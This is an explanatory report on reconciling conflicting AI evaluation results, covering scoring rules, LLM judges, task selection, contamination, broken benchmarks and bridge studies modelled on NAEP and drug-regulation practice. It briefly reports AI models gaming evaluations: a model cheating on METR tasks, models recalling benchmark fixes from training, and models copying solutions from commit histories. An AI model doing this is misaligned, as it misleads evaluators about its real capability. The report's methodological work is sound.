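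METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats. Rescoring can show how much of a gap comes from the rule for scoring cheating, but only new runs can show how Sol would have done if clearer instructions had stopped it from cheating.

Time horizons also depend on how evaluators calculate each task's length from human attempts. METR normally uses the average time of the successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an informal re-analysis of METR's data, found that taking failed human attempts into account raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time of horizons across model generations changed by less than 10% in every variation. Two evaluators with different rules for human times could therefore publish quite different horizons for the same model and still agree about the trend.

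### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

Most readers would agree that cheating in the Sol evaluation shouldn't count as success. Choosing between two scoring rules is harder when both are reasonable definitions of finished work. SWE-bench Verified counts a bug as fixed if the model's patch (its proposed change to the code) passes automatic tests. A real software project accepts a patch only when a maintainer (someone responsible for the code) agrees to merge it.

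In March 2026, METR published a comparison of the two standards. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects and asked them to review 296 patches by five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues and came from Epoch AI's earlier runs. Reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They decided whether to merge each patch or request changes, and gave their main reason. The main analysis used patches that had passed the tests and assumed that maintainers would reject all the others. A small check supported that assumption, since the tests had rejected a valid patch on only 1 of 27 issues.

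Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a merge rate of 34% becomes a corrected score of 50%.

After this correction, the merge rate averaged 24.2 points below the test score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. These gaps imply that the five models passed the tests on about 58% of issues, while maintainers would have merged about 23% of their patches, or 33% after the correction. According to METR, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass. Some rejected patches had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the bug.

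The standard error understates the uncertainty in the gap. METR's intervals leave out the uncertainty in the 68%, which comes from only 47 patches and could plausibly be from 55% to 81%. Over that range, the corrected gap would run from about 16 to 30 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so it is unclear whether the project or the reviewer was unusually strict.

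Both scores can be accurate. The test score measures how often a model's patch produces the behaviour the tests check, and it is cheap enough to compare many models. The merge rate measures how often a maintainer would accept the model's first attempt unchanged, which is closer to what a company needs to plan how much human review to pay for. METR does not claim that the models were unable to satisfy maintainers. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after review. The models are also from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

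A difference in scoring standard could easily produce the 17-point gap between A and B. It can produce a much larger gap in time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when METR used the tests and about 8 minutes when it used the maintainers' decisions, although both figures are imprecise because SWE-bench has too narrow a range of task lengths.

### When a language model does the grading

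Human review is slow and expensive, so many evaluators have a language model grade the outputs instead. In safety benchmarks, the evaluator often sends a system harmful requests and has a *judge* model decide whether each response is harmful. The judge's instructions are part of the scoring rule, but evaluators often treat them as a minor detail.

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested how much a judge's instructions matter by rescoring stored responses. Six models each answered the 400 requests in HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark. Zhang wrote twelve prompts for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Six called for a claim-by-claim assessment and six for one overall verdict. Half of each group also described the judge as an expert. Zhang worded each of the four combinations three ways and used the same definition of harm in all twelve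 prompts.

DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt, a difference of 24.2 points. Most of this difference came from wording alone. With claim-by-claim assessment and an expert judge, the rate was 13.3% under one wording and 33.3% under another. GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points, so again no fixed adjustment would work for every model.

The prompts changed some rankings too. GLM-5 looked less safe than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under every claim-by-claim prompt, but slightly safer under some of the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the judge, so it was grading its own responses in that comparison, which is a reason for extra caution. Large differences between models persisted, and DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under all twelve prompts.

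The disagreements were mostly about copyright. The share of copyright requests the judge scored as harmful changed by 39.6 percentage points between prompts, compared with 5.4 points or less in every other category. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so this change alone could move the overall rate by about 10 points. Two evaluators who disagree about a model's HarmBench score should therefore compare their copyright verdicts first. They may agree about cybercrime and chemical weapons and differ only on when a paraphrase of a protected text counts as harmful.

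Simple percentages of agreement can hide such disputes. If two judges each call 10% of responses harmful at random, they will agree on 82% of responses by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by luck) / (1 − agreement expected by luck)

Judges who agree on 93% of those responses would have a kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Zhang's twelve prompts had an average kappa of 0.62 with a single judge. In a second experiment with three judge models, the average fell to 0.47. That drop can't be attributed to the models alone, because each received different prompts. GLM-5, the strictest of the three, received the wordings that had also made Claude Sonnet 4.6 strict.

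Zhang warns that none of this shows which prompt is right. A rate of 37.5% might come from an overcautious judge, or a rate of 13.3% from a lax one, and the twelve prompts have no correct answers to check against. The middle of the range isn't the safest guess either, because it depends on which prompts Zhang happened to write. To find out which prompt is right, people would have to label the disputed responses using a definition of harm that both evaluators accept. If the evaluators can't agree on a definition, their rates measure different things, and each evaluator should publish its rate with the name of the judge model and the full prompt.

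## Checking which tasks each evaluator used

Two evaluators can test the same system with the same elicitation and scoring rule and still get different results because they used different tasks. Both results can be correct, because a system can be good at one task population and mediocre at another.

Two evaluators can both report a score for "coding" even though they used different tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, all in Python, while SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor from the company Scale AI, has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). The choice of tasks can also change which of two models ranks higher. In Epoch AI's *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on an index of general capability but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

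### The task-population checklist

| Check | What to compare in the two records | A mismatch that could cause a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Task list and version | Hashes of the tasks, and the benchmark's version | One evaluator ran the set before a correction, the other after it |
| Domain | The share of tasks in each field and of each kind | Only one set has cyber tasks |
| Difficulty and length | Human completion times, or other systems' success rates on the same tasks | One set consists mostly of tasks that every strong system solves |
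| Public or held-out status | Who has seen the tasks and answers, including the developer | The system met one set in training |
| Selection | Who chose the tasks, and whether they had already seen results | A developer reports the benchmarks that suit its model |
| Exclusions | Every task left out, with the reason | One evaluator dropped the tasks that crashed its servers |
| Broken tasks | Known faults, and what the evaluator did about them | Correct work fails in one set only |

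Some mismatches between task sets have little effect on scores. CAISI describes SWE-bench Verified as 489 problems, 11 fewer than the full set of 500, but leaving out those 11 can change a score by at most about 2 points.

Task length can matter a lot, even when the domain, system and evaluator stay the same. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, with older closed-weight models. On 70 narrow cyber tasks, V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On "The Last Ones", the 32-step network attack, it didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks to test on.

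When a task set is described as "held-out", readers also need to know which developers it was held out from. OpenAI has access to some of FrontierMath's private problems, so the same set may be unseen by one developer's models but not by another's.

### The conflict over DeepSeek V4 Pro

The clearest recent conflict about tasks also involved V4 Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026. CAISI evaluated the model the same month. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's published results showed V4 Pro performing on par with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about 2 months old. In CAISI's own tests, it performed on par with GPT-5, which was about 8 months old.

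CAISI inferred the 2-month gap from DeepSeek's scores, but DeepSeek's own technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives a larger one, putting the model "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier on reasoning. ForkLog's *DeepSeek Unveils a Rival to Claude, ChatGPT, and Gemini* reports that V4 Pro scored 67% in DeepSeek's internal coding test, against 47% for Sonnet 4.5 and 70% for Opus 4.5. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* considers DeepSeek's estimate broadly consistent with a US lead of about seven months. The disagreement is therefore smaller than 2 months against 8, but it still needs explaining.

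The two task lists share only two benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek's list has 22 benchmarks, which cover knowledge, mathematics, coding, long documents, web search and tool use, while CAISI's has nine. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | V4 Pro's gap to GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 39 |
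| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% | 7 |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 34 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 5 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% | 6 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (held out) | 79% | 63% | 46% | 33 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% | 3 |
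| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 0 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% | 3 |

CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 hard "capture the flag" challenges, in which a system has to break into software and find a hidden string. PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, tests whether a system can rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 is ARC Prize's set of abstract puzzles.

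CAISI says it committed to this suite in advance, which would rule out running thirty tests and reporting the nine on which V4 Pro did worst. The suite could still be unrepresentative, since an evaluator could also commit in advance to a suite made up entirely of cyber tasks. One of CAISI's charts shows only benchmarks on which V4 Pro lags, so the full table is a better guide.

To combine the nine results, CAISI used a simple form of *item response theory*, a method for grading students who sat different exams. Every model has an ability θ, every task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

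P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimated abilities and difficulties together from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then put the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro gives it about 14 times the odds of success, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

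The method accounts for the difficulty of tasks, which a plain average of scores does not. But it gives each model only one ability score, so it can't show that a model is strong at mathematics and weak at hacking. The score for such a model falls somewhere between its strengths and weaknesses, depending on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI gave each of the five domains equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain.

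### How much the weights matter

V4 Pro's gap to GPT-5.5 averages 33.5 points on the two held-out sets and 9 points on the other seven. If w is the share of the total weight on held-out tasks, the overall gap is

gap = 9(1 − w) + 33.5w = 9 + 24.5w

The gap is 9 points if held-out tasks get no weight, 14.4 points if all nine benchmarks count equally (w = 2/9), and 33.5 points if only held-out tasks count. V4 Pro's results are the same in all three calculations.

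CAISI's equal weighting of domains puts w at 0.3, because ARC-AGI-2 is the whole of one domain and PortBench is half of another. The formula then gives 16.4 points, but applying CAISI's weights to every row of the table gives 20. The formula treats the seven other benchmarks alike, whereas CAISI's weights make CTF-Archive-Diamond, the only cyber test, count for a fifth of the total. (CAISI applied its weights when it fitted the abilities, not to percentages, so the 20 points only illustrate their effect.)

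The held-out tests also differ from the public ones in domain and difficulty, so the table can't show that the extra 24.5 points are the amount by which training on public benchmarks inflated V4 Pro's other scores. ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning, so there is no public one to compare it with. All three mathematics tests are too easy to show a large gap between strong models. The largest gap, 39 points, is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI describes as public. The gap on the other six public benchmarks averages only 4 points.

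Software engineering offers the best comparison because it has a public test, SWE-bench Verified, and a held-out one, PortBench. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 34 on PortBench. With a standard error of about 6 points, chance can't explain the PortBench gap. But PortBench involves rewriting a whole program rather than fixing a bug, and CAISI allowed twice as many tokens for it. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 73% on SWE-bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, almost the same as V4 Pro's 74% and 44%. If training on public tasks explains V4 Pro's uneven results, it probably has to explain GPT-5.4 mini's too. PortBench may simply separate strong models from weaker ones better than SWE-bench Verified does.

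The comparison with Opus 4.6 resolves much of the conflict. On the six public benchmarks other than CTF-Archive-Diamond, V4 Pro scored 0.7 points higher than Opus 4.6 on average. On the remaining three benchmarks, it trailed by 14, 16 and 17 points. The dispute is mostly about which tasks should count, because CAISI's own data contain both findings: V4 Pro matches a model about 2 months older on some tasks and falls well short of it on others.

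### Criticisms of the 8-month estimate

In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of their newsletter on open models, Brand and Lambert (2026) trace V4 Pro's low rating to the same three benchmarks and object to each.

The first objection is that V4 Pro ran only a subset of CTF-Archive-Diamond. CAISI confirms in a footnote that it *imputed* the 32%, using the item response model to predict the rest. CAISI doesn't give the size of the subset or a standard error for this score, even in its July table of standard errors. The objection is serious because the largest gap in the table rests partly on a prediction.

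Outsiders can't check PortBench for faulty tests because CAISI describes it as non-public. CAISI promised a detailed description, but its July assessment of GLM-5.2 contains only a short one. Keeping the tasks private protects them from ending up in training data, so CAISI can't publish them without giving up the benchmark's main advantage. Letting an independent reviewer examine the tasks under a confidentiality agreement would help.

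For ARC-AGI-2, CAISI reports the mean score across tasks and says that this differs from the official method, so its 46% isn't comparable with the scores on ARC Prize's leaderboard. This difference matters less for the gap to GPT-5.5, because CAISI scored both models the same way.

The table can also show how much of the gap depends on the three disputed benchmarks. With equal weight on each remaining domain, removing CTF-Archive-Diamond alone reduces the average gap from 20 points to 15, and removing only PortBench or only ARC-AGI-2 reduces it to about 17. Removing all three reduces it to 5, so most of the gap remains for a reader who accepts one of the objections, but not for a reader who accepts them all.

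Brand and Lambert also criticise CAISI's simple harness, which they think understates what models can do in products such as Claude Code. CAISI says it kept the harness and budgets the same to make models comparable. DeepSeek's own coding tests also used a minimal harness, with one tool for running commands and one for editing files, so the harness probably doesn't explain why DeepSeek's results looked better. Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

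### What each estimate of the open-weight lag measures

Other organisations have published shorter lags for open-weight models. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of 4 months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. AISI finds a lag of 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

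| Estimate | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 months | V4 Pro | Benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, as interpreted by CAISI |
| 3 to 6 months | V4 Pro | Reasoning benchmarks, as interpreted by DeepSeek |
| About 8 months | V4 Pro | CAISI's suite, with equal weight on five domains |
| 4 months on average | The best open-weight models since January 2026 | The benchmarks in Epoch AI's index |
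| 4 to 7 months | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | AISI's narrow cyber tasks and simulated networks |

These estimates conflict much less than they seem to. AISI's range fits GLM-5.2 well, since that model matched Opus 4.6 (four months older) on the narrow tasks and Opus 4.5 (almost seven months older) on "The Last Ones". It fits V4 Pro less well, since V4 Pro did worse on "The Last Ones" than a model seven months older, and its lag there must therefore be longer than seven months.

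CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 also depend on the domain. Overall, CAISI rated the model similar to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. On cyber tasks alone, it rated GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, as AISI had on the narrow tasks. The two institutes used different cyber tasks but reached the same result, which suggests that the difference between "8 months" and "4 to 7 months" comes more from the choice of models and domains than from the methods.

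Converting a gap in ability into months is also difficult, because the conversion depends on how fast the frontier was moving at the time. Epoch AI puts the average gap at 8 index points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. An 8-point gap can evidently correspond to a lag of four months or a much longer one.

None of the estimates suits every purpose. A network defender who wants to know when today's best hacking ability will be available without safeguards should use AISI's estimate, and pay most attention to the long attacks if those are the main threat. AISI and CAISI both relied on ExploitBench in their joint assessment of Kimi K3. When two institutes share a benchmark, the choice of tasks can't cause them to disagree. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 but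 fell far short of the leading US models.

### Contaminated tasks

*Contamination* means that a system was trained on the test's tasks or answers. It can raise scores on public tasks more than on new ones, so two evaluators may get very different results if one uses a public set and the other a private set.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI investigated this problem in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to create. Researchers had GPT-5 question three other models about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the official fix and tried different ways of getting the other model to reveal it. One judge model scored how much task-specific detail the other model revealed, and a second checked whether GPT-5 had revealed too much itself. All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the official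 fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the line of code that fixed the bug.

This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks. It doesn't show how much that raised their scores, since a model may remember a fix it could have found anyway. To estimate the effect, an analyst could compare each system's success rate on tasks from before and after its training cutoff, provided the two groups are equally hard. If one system's success rate is much lower on the newer tasks and other systems show a smaller drop, that system has probably benefited from contamination.

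### Broken tasks

Contamination distorts results most when a task is also broken. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for, so an engineer could fix the problem properly and still fail. GPT-5.2's private reasoning included the detail that the parameter had appeared in a later version of the software. A system that has seen the answer in training can pass such a task even when a better engineer would fail it.

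OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of the code that the description didn't require.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned.
- The other 5.1% had various faults.

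If the rest of the benchmark is sound, a system that solved everything except the 82 tasks would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for legitimate improvement. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI looked only at tasks that o3 often failed, and faulty tests are more common among those.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). A separate audit, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found only 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

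These audits disagree mainly because they counted different faults. OpenAI included tasks with tests so weak that incomplete work passes, while the LessWrong audit counted only tasks that a system can't fairly solve. Weak tests were the main fault in 4.1% of tasks according to OpenAI's agents and in 9.4% according to its engineers. Without those tasks, OpenAI's totals fall to 23% and 25%, close to the upper end of the LessWrong audit's range.

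By the same arithmetic, a system that passed every task except the unfairly strict or misleading ones would score about 75 to 77% on SWE-bench Pro, but the best model scored 80.3%. Either the auditors flagged some tasks that a good system can solve, or the model passed some by guessing or using prior knowledge. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

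Private tasks can also be faulty. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's mathematics problems. After human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update affected 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part. If the recorded answers to all 19 were wrong, a system that solved every Tier 4 problem correctly would have scored 62% before the update.

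Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, says that the correction raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly the same. The same system can therefore score very differently on the old and new versions. An analyst who has task-level results from both evaluators can recompute both scores using only the sound tasks that both ran. It is best to decide which tasks to exclude without knowing which evaluator the exclusions will favour, and to check the tasks the system passed as well as those it failed.

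### Re-weighting by task type

If two evaluators ran the same types of task in different proportions, an analyst can calculate what each would have reported with the same mix. The method is to take each evaluator's success rate on each type, multiply it by that type's share of the target mix, and add up the results:

re-weighted score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here p₁ is the success rate on the first type of task, w₁ is that type's share of the target mix, and the shares add up to 1. In the running example, A might have used mostly short tasks and B mostly long ones.

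| | Short tasks | Long tasks | Published score | With half short and half long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 340 of 400 (85%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 78% | 67.5% |
| B | 160 of 200 (80%) | 145 of 300 (48%) | 61% | 64.2% |

Re-weighting reduces the gap from 17 to 3.3 points. The gap's standard error rises from 2.9 to 3.3 points because A's 100 long tasks now carry half the weight. The remaining gap is one standard error, so there is no reason to look for a further cause.

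The target mix should come from the intended use. If 70% of the buyer's work is short tasks, the re-weighted scores are 74.5% for A and 70.5% for B, both above the required 70%. An analyst should define the task types before looking at the results, because some of the many ways to sort 1,000 tasks would close almost any gap by chance. Each type also has to contain similar tasks in both sets, which would not be the case if A's "long" tasks took people four hours and B's took them two days. Re-weighted scores are also less reliable when a type has few tasks. AISI's 70 narrow tasks include only 8 at expert level, so any mix that puts most of its weight on expert tasks would rest on very little data.

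Re-weighting cannot make up for a type of task that one evaluator never ran. If B had run no long tasks, it would have no success rate on them to put in the formula. Setting the weight of long tasks to zero would make the two scores comparable, but only as estimates of performance on short tasks. The DeepSeek conflict has such gaps on both sides. DeepSeek's list has no offensive cyber benchmark, and CAISI's nine benchmarks include no test of web search.

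An evaluator can use a statistical model to predict the missing results, as CAISI did for part of CTF-Archive-Diamond, but this assumes that performance on one type of task carries over to another. That assumption can be badly wrong. V4 Pro roughly equals Opus 4.6 on six public benchmarks, and someone who had only those results would have predicted similar scores on the other three, missing by about 15 points on each. Only new runs can show how a system performs on a type of task it has never attempted.

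## Running a bridge study

Comparing the records may leave several differences between A and B that could each explain part of the gap. The records can't show how much each difference matters, so a bridge study uses new runs to measure how the score changes as one evaluator's conditions replace the other's.

An exact replication repeats one evaluation with nothing changed, to test whether the result recurs. If A reruns its protocol and gets 78% again, and B reruns its own and gets 61% again, both results are repeatable, but the reruns don't show why they differ. A bridge study deliberately changes something to find out why. The replications still need to come first, because the gap might disappear when the evaluators repeat their work.

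### How school testing developed the method

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested national samples of American pupils since 1969. In 1986, the reading scores of 9- and 17-year-olds had fallen so sharply in two years that officials did not believe the results. The scores of 13-year-olds looked normal, and publishers of other tests had seen no similar decline. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that officials had considered the sampling, the statistics, the types of question and the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger on a day of testing, but had not found the cause.

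Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out NAEP's procedural changes since 1984, and concluded that the existing data were not enough to estimate their effect. The pupils and the test had changed together, so no analysis of the old records could separate their effects.

NAEP therefore gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions to pupils in 1988. Because pupils from the same year took both, a change in reading ability over time could not explain a gap between the versions. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues published the analysis in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990). *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reports their conclusion that the sharp declines probably arose because pupils in 1986 saw the 1984 questions in a different context.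 A slight decline remained at all three ages. NAEP did not consider the results fully understood and again left the 1986 scores out of its report on trends.

The case matters for AI evaluations because the questions had not changed. A set of 500 tasks run in a new harness may also be a different test, even if every task's hash is unchanged.

NAEP kept one test fixed to measure long-term trends and let another change with the curriculum. But the difficulty of a fixed test can still change. Kolen, in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, mentions a question about acid rain that NAEP asked from 1978 to 1988. The question became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because pupils had become better at science. Contamination can similarly make a public AI benchmark easier.

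### Two ways to link tests

Making scores from different versions of a test comparable is called *test equating*. NAEP used two methods when it moved its mathematics test from paper to tablets in 2017, and each depends on a different assumption:

- *Common-item linking* connected the paper tests of 2015 and 2017 through the questions they shared. It assumes that the shared questions are as hard as they were before.
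- *Common-population linking* connected the paper and tablet versions of 2017, which NAEP gave to random groups of pupils, mostly within the same schools. It assumes that the groups are equally able.

The second assumption is easier to satisfy with AI systems than with pupils. A pupil who takes a test twice may remember the questions, but an evaluator can run the same checkpoint under both sets of conditions without carrying over any memory from the first run. The first assumption is harder to satisfy, because changing the harness can make some tasks much more difficult without affecting others.

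A bridge study reveals less when many things change at once. In 2004 NAEP replaced old reading passages, removed the "I don't know" option, stopped reading mathematics questions aloud from a tape, gave each subject its own booklet and made accommodations for pupils with disabilities or limited English. About 14,000 pupils per subject took the old version and 22,000 to 24,000 the new one. NAEP's *Comparison of Bridge and Modified Assessments* reports average scores only 2 or 3 points apart on a 500-point scale. But the analysts had first removed the pupils with accommodations, set the two averages equal and then put those pupils back, so the small differences can't show whether the new version was harder overall. The study let NAEP continue its trend line and check that no group of pupils had fared very differently, but it couldn't separate the effects of the individual changes.

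Donoghue and Xu describe a cleaner design in *2024 NAEP Digital Device Bridge Study for Mathematics and Reading*. Pupils in their final year of school took the test on either a Surface Pro or a Chromebook, with the same questions, timing and procedures. In mathematics they averaged 37.8% on the Surface Pro and 37.7% on the Chromebook. The difference of 0.1 percentage points had a standard error of 0.29, so it would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 1 point. They also compared the devices within 13 groups of pupils, since an average difference of zero can hide a gain for one group and a loss for another. None of these differences was significant.

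*Measuring Change in a Changing World* (Ho, 2022) ranks bridge studies by what they can still deliver if the link between the old and new tests fails. A "bronze" study puts a few old questions into the new test. A "silver" study gives both complete tests at the later date, and a "gold" study gives both at two dates, which also shows whether the effect of switching tests changes over time. The equivalent of a gold study for AI evaluations would run both protocols on two generations of models.

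### The drug regulators' version

Drug regulators face a similar problem when a company has tested a medicine in one region and wants to sell it in another. ICH's *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998), an international guideline known as E5, defines a *bridging study* as a study done in the new region so that regulators can apply the foreign data there. They can apply the data only if the medicine works similarly in both populations, or if a change of dose can correct for the differences.

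Regulators should request only the additional data they need to judge this, and in most cases one successful trial is enough. If the medicine is unlikely to behave differently between populations and medical practice is similar, they may not need a bridging study. Under the guideline, the foreign data carry over if the response is similar. If a different dose gives similar safety and efficacy, the data can often carry over with the dose adjusted. If the study fails to confirm safety and efficacy, the company needs more clinical trials.

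A bridge between AI evaluations may have to link two tests, as NAEP's studies do, and two populations, as a study under E5 does, because A and B can differ in how they test and in which tasks they test on. ICH also warns that a study large enough to confirm efficacy may be too small to assess safety, since detecting serious side effects that occur in about 1% of patients generally takes about 300 patients. A bridge study of 100 tasks may similarly explain a large gap in success rates but miss a fault that crashes one run in a hundred.

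### The procedure

1. Write down each side's predictions. A might blame B's harness and predict that its own harness would score 77% on B's tasks. B might blame A's easy tasks and predict 62% for the same run. Predictions made afterwards tend to fit whatever happened.
2. Fix the system. Both sides use the same dated checkpoint, host, reasoning effort and safeguards, and they mix the runs for different conditions over the same days. Anthropic's engineers have noticed pass rates moving with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the API, although they have not measured the effect.
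3. Reproduce each original result, this time on the disputed tasks and not only on a familiar benchmark. If 10% of 500 tasks change outcome between identical runs, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points, so a repeat of A's 78% should land between about 75% and 81%. A result far outside that range means that some unrecorded condition has changed, and the evaluators have to find it before they go on.
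4. Swap one condition at a time, starting with the one that the transcripts make most suspicious. Everything else stays as it was in the reproduced run.
5. Cross the main suspects, which means running every combination of their settings. Two conditions with two settings each need four combinations, and seven conditions would need 128, so the records have to narrow the list first. ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses at six levels of effort are a crossed design of this kind.
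6. Analyse by task. A harness that gains 60 tasks and loses 50 has changed a great deal, although the score moves by only 10 tasks.

Rerunning only the tasks on which A and B disagreed biases the result, though it may cost less. Some of B's failures on those tasks were bad luck, so B would pass more of them the second time even if nothing changed. Rerunning a random sample of all the tasks avoids this problem.

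### Splitting the 17-point gap

Suppose the records of A and B leave two possible causes of the conflict, the harness and the choice of tasks. The evaluators run the same checkpoint in all four combinations of harness and task set, with 500 tasks in each, and reproduce both original results exactly.

| | Tasks A | Tasks B | Difference between task sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness A | 78% | 74% | 4 points |
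| Harness B | 66% | 61% | 5 points |
| Difference between harnesses | 12 points | 13 points | |

Averaging each pair of differences gives the two effects:

harness effect = ½ [(78 − 66) + (74 − 61)] = 12.5 points

task effect = ½ [(78 − 74) + (66 − 61)] = 4.5 points

The differences in harness and tasks together make up the 17-point gap. For A's harness on B's tasks, A predicted a score of 77% and B predicted 62%. The actual score was 74%, much closer to A's prediction. Both sides were partly right, but the harness accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as the tasks did.

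If the four cells are independent, the standard error of either effect is half the square root of the sum of the four squared standard errors, or about 2 points, which gives each effect a margin of about plus or minus 4 points. Both harnesses ran the same tasks, however, so the cells are not quite independent. If a fifth of the tasks change outcome when the harness changes, pairing the results by task narrows the margin for the harness effect to 2.7 points. The margin for the task effect widens to about 5 points, because a set that happens to contain easier tasks raises both scores in its column. The harness effect is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the 4.5-point task effect could be if the two sets are samples from larger task populations.

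The split works because the interaction is small, meaning that the harness makes about the same difference on both sets of tasks:

interaction = (78 − 66) − (74 − 61) = −1 point

Suppose harness B had scored 76% on tasks A instead of 66%. Perhaps it drops old messages, which does little harm on A's short tasks but a lot on B's long ones. Switching the harness then lowers the score by 2 points on tasks A and 13 on tasks B, an interaction of −11. The evaluators can no longer say how much of the gap is due to the harness, because the harness's effect depends on the tasks.

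The formulas would still give averages of 7.5 points for the harness and 9.5 for the tasks, which add up to 17. The two averages always add up to the total difference, whatever the numbers in the table, so the sum is no evidence that the split is meaningful. In this version, the evaluators should report that the system scores poorly with harness B on tasks B and leave out the two averages.

An evaluator who started from A's conditions and changed only one thing at a time would have missed this interaction. Changing the harness alone would have lowered the score by 2 points and changing the tasks alone by 4, leaving 11 of the 17 points unexplained. Only the fourth cell, which combines both changes, shows that most of the drop occurs when they are made together.

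Even in the clean version, 12.5 points is the effect of the whole harness, so the evaluators would still need to find the setting responsible. They would start from harness B and replace its settings with A's one by one, beginning with those that look most likely from the transcripts.

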